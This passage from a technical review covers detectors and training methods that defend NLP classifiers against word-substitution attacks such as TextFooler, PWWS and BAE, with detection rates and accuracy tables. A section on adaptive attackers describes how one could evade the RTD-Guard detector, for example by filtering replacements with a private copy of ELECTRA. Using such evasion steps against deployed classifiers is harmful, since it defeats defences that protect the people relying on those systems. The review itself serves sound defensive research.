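The detector loses little by skipping words because most of them don't help it detect altered text. In AG News items altered by TextFooler and their originals, about 70% of words changed the prediction in at most one of the three times they were restored. Across the paper's tests, an average of 86% of the words skipped based on the gradient were of this kind.

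GradMLMD needs the victim model's weights, which restricts a defender less than an attacker because the defender often owns the model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of clean and altered texts. With BERT as the victim and TextFooler as the attack, GradMLMD correctly classified 97.9% of AG News texts and 95.0% of IMDB reviews as clean or altered, but only 86.8% of the short texts from film reviews in SST-2. They didn't test it against BERT-Attack or BAE.

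Masking alone provides much of the signal. When Zhang and colleagues left the masks in place instead of restoring the words, accuracy on TextFooler's AG News texts fell only from 97.9% to 94.7%. Restoring the words helped more against PWWS, where accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.3% without it.

### Looking for replaced words

RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced tokens. During ELECTRA's training, a small masked language model replaces some of the tokens in a text, and ELECTRA learns to tell which ones are original. Zhu and colleagues use it without further training:

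1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It submits the text to the victim with and without the masks, and records the victim's confidence in the class it chose for the unmasked text.
4. It squares the difference between the two confidences and flags the text if the result is above a threshold, normally 0.09. This corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence.

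In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the classifier again labelled the item science and technology, with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, giving a score of at least 0.25.

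The detector needs the victim's scores but not its weights, and it uses two queries per text. It took 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, while the perplexity filter took 123. These are the shares of altered texts it caught with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts:

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
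| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| TextFooler with Morris and colleagues' stricter limits | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

BAE's fluency gave it almost no protection against RTD-Guard. GPT-2 calculates a word's probability only from the words before it, so a replacement can be fairly probable and still conflict with the rest of the review. ELECTRA uses the words on both sides, and it was trained on replacements generated by a masked language model, as BAE's are. RTD-Guard would probably also catch many of BERT-Attack's texts for the same reason, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that attack.

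ELECTRA also seems better than the gradient at choosing several words to mask. In a clean review, the words with the largest gradients are often the ones that express the opinion, so masking them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. The words that ELECTRA rates most likely to have been replaced in clean text are more often names or rare words, which affect the prediction less.

A 10% false alarm rate would still be a problem. If 10 of every 10,000 texts are altered, a detector that catches 98% of them finds about 10, but it also flags about 1,000 clean texts. Roughly one flagged text in a hundred would be a real attack. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

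### Attackers who know about the detector

Song and colleagues point out that a defence should be judged against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. This is a good rule because, as Jain and colleagues note, attackers have so far broken detectors for altered images, even when the detector's weights were secret.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such an attacker, so their detection rates apply only to attacks designed solely to fool the classifier. These attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, which often leaves the classifier with low confidence in its new prediction and makes the change easy to undo. Hauser and colleagues also did not test such an attacker when they evaluated random word replacement as a defence.

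An attacker could adapt to RTD-Guard by privately running ELECTRA, which is public, and discarding any replacement it flags. The attacker could also keep changing words until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer, or spread the changes over more words than the five that RTD-Guard masks. Checking the detector's full score would take one extra query per candidate text, roughly doubling the number of queries in the search. These adaptations would probably lower the attack's success rate, but the published tests don't show by how much.

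Zhang and colleagues argue that GradMLMD would be hard to evade because a masked language model represents normal text, and an attack has to depart from normal text to succeed. That argument is weaker for BERT-based attacks, because if an attacker chooses a replacement that RoBERTa ranks among its top three, the detector may put the attacker's word back. The detector would still make the attack harder, since such an attacker would have far fewer words to choose from than BERT-Attack's 48 per position.

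### Making the classifier less sensitive

Some classifiers resist word replacement without a separate defence. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a greedy attack that uses BERT's suggested replacements against a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text. In 49 of 50 texts, the search found no replacement worth making, which suggests that the classifier's evidence is spread over the whole text. Replacing letters with lookalike characters fooled the classifier 41% of the time, but converting those characters back cut this to 2%.

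Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train classifiers to react less to small changes. Their method uses a Growth Bound Matrix, M, which gives an upper limit for each derivative of a model's outputs:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every allowed input x

Here Fᵢ is output number i and xⱼ is input number j. If a word replacement changes the input numbers by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

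Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

For example, if limits on the model allow the output to change by at most 0.5 per unit of one input number and 2 per unit of another, a replacement that changes those numbers by 0.4 and 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Unlike HotFlip's estimate, this bound also holds for large changes, because the limits apply at every point between the original and replacement inputs.

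During training, the method minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and all the entries in M:

(1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

A larger β makes the model less sensitive but can reduce its accuracy on clean text. Bouri and Saoud report these accuracies on IMDB. The BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and the CNN is a convolutional network.

| Classifier | Attack | Ordinary training, under attack | Growth Bound training, under attack | Growth Bound training, clean text |
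|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | PWWS | 0.2% | 76.8% | 89.6% |
| BiLSTM | Genetic | 1.6% | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| BiLSTM | PSO | 0.3% | 84.3% | 89.6% |
| CNN | PWWS | 0.6% | 76.3% | 90.2% |
| BERT-based | TextFooler | 10.3% | 90.6% | 92.1% |

The gains are large, and accuracy on clean text didn't fall. The method also took only 25 seconds per pass through the training data for the BiLSTM, compared with almost five minutes for an older method that computes guaranteed bounds. The faster method worked less well on S4, a newer kind of network for long sequences, which reached only 43% to 53% accuracy under three attacks.

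The BERT result is harder to interpret because some of the difference may come from the change of model. Bouri and Saoud kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a separate network on its output, while the 10.3% seems to come from an ordinary BERT classifier.

The paper's introduction describes 84.3% as "certified" accuracy, meaning that no allowed replacement could change those predictions. But the results table gives 84.3% as the accuracy under the PSO attack, which shows only that this one attack failed to change them. For the BiLSTM, the researchers computed the matrix only for the last step in each direction, so the matrix alone doesn't limit the effect of a word earlier in the review.

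These attacks appear to have searched for texts that fool the trained classifier itself, which is a harder test than the two detectors faced. But Bouri and Saoud didn't try gradient attacks or words proposed by BERT. For the BiLSTM and CNN, they allowed a word to be replaced only by its eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, while BERT-Attack can choose much more distant words. Training Tamber and colleagues' reward model on HotFlip swaps did little to protect it against masked-model swaps, so success against synonyms may not carry over to BERT-Attack either. The method also assumes that the text keeps its length, so it doesn't cover the insertions and merges that BAE and CLARE use.
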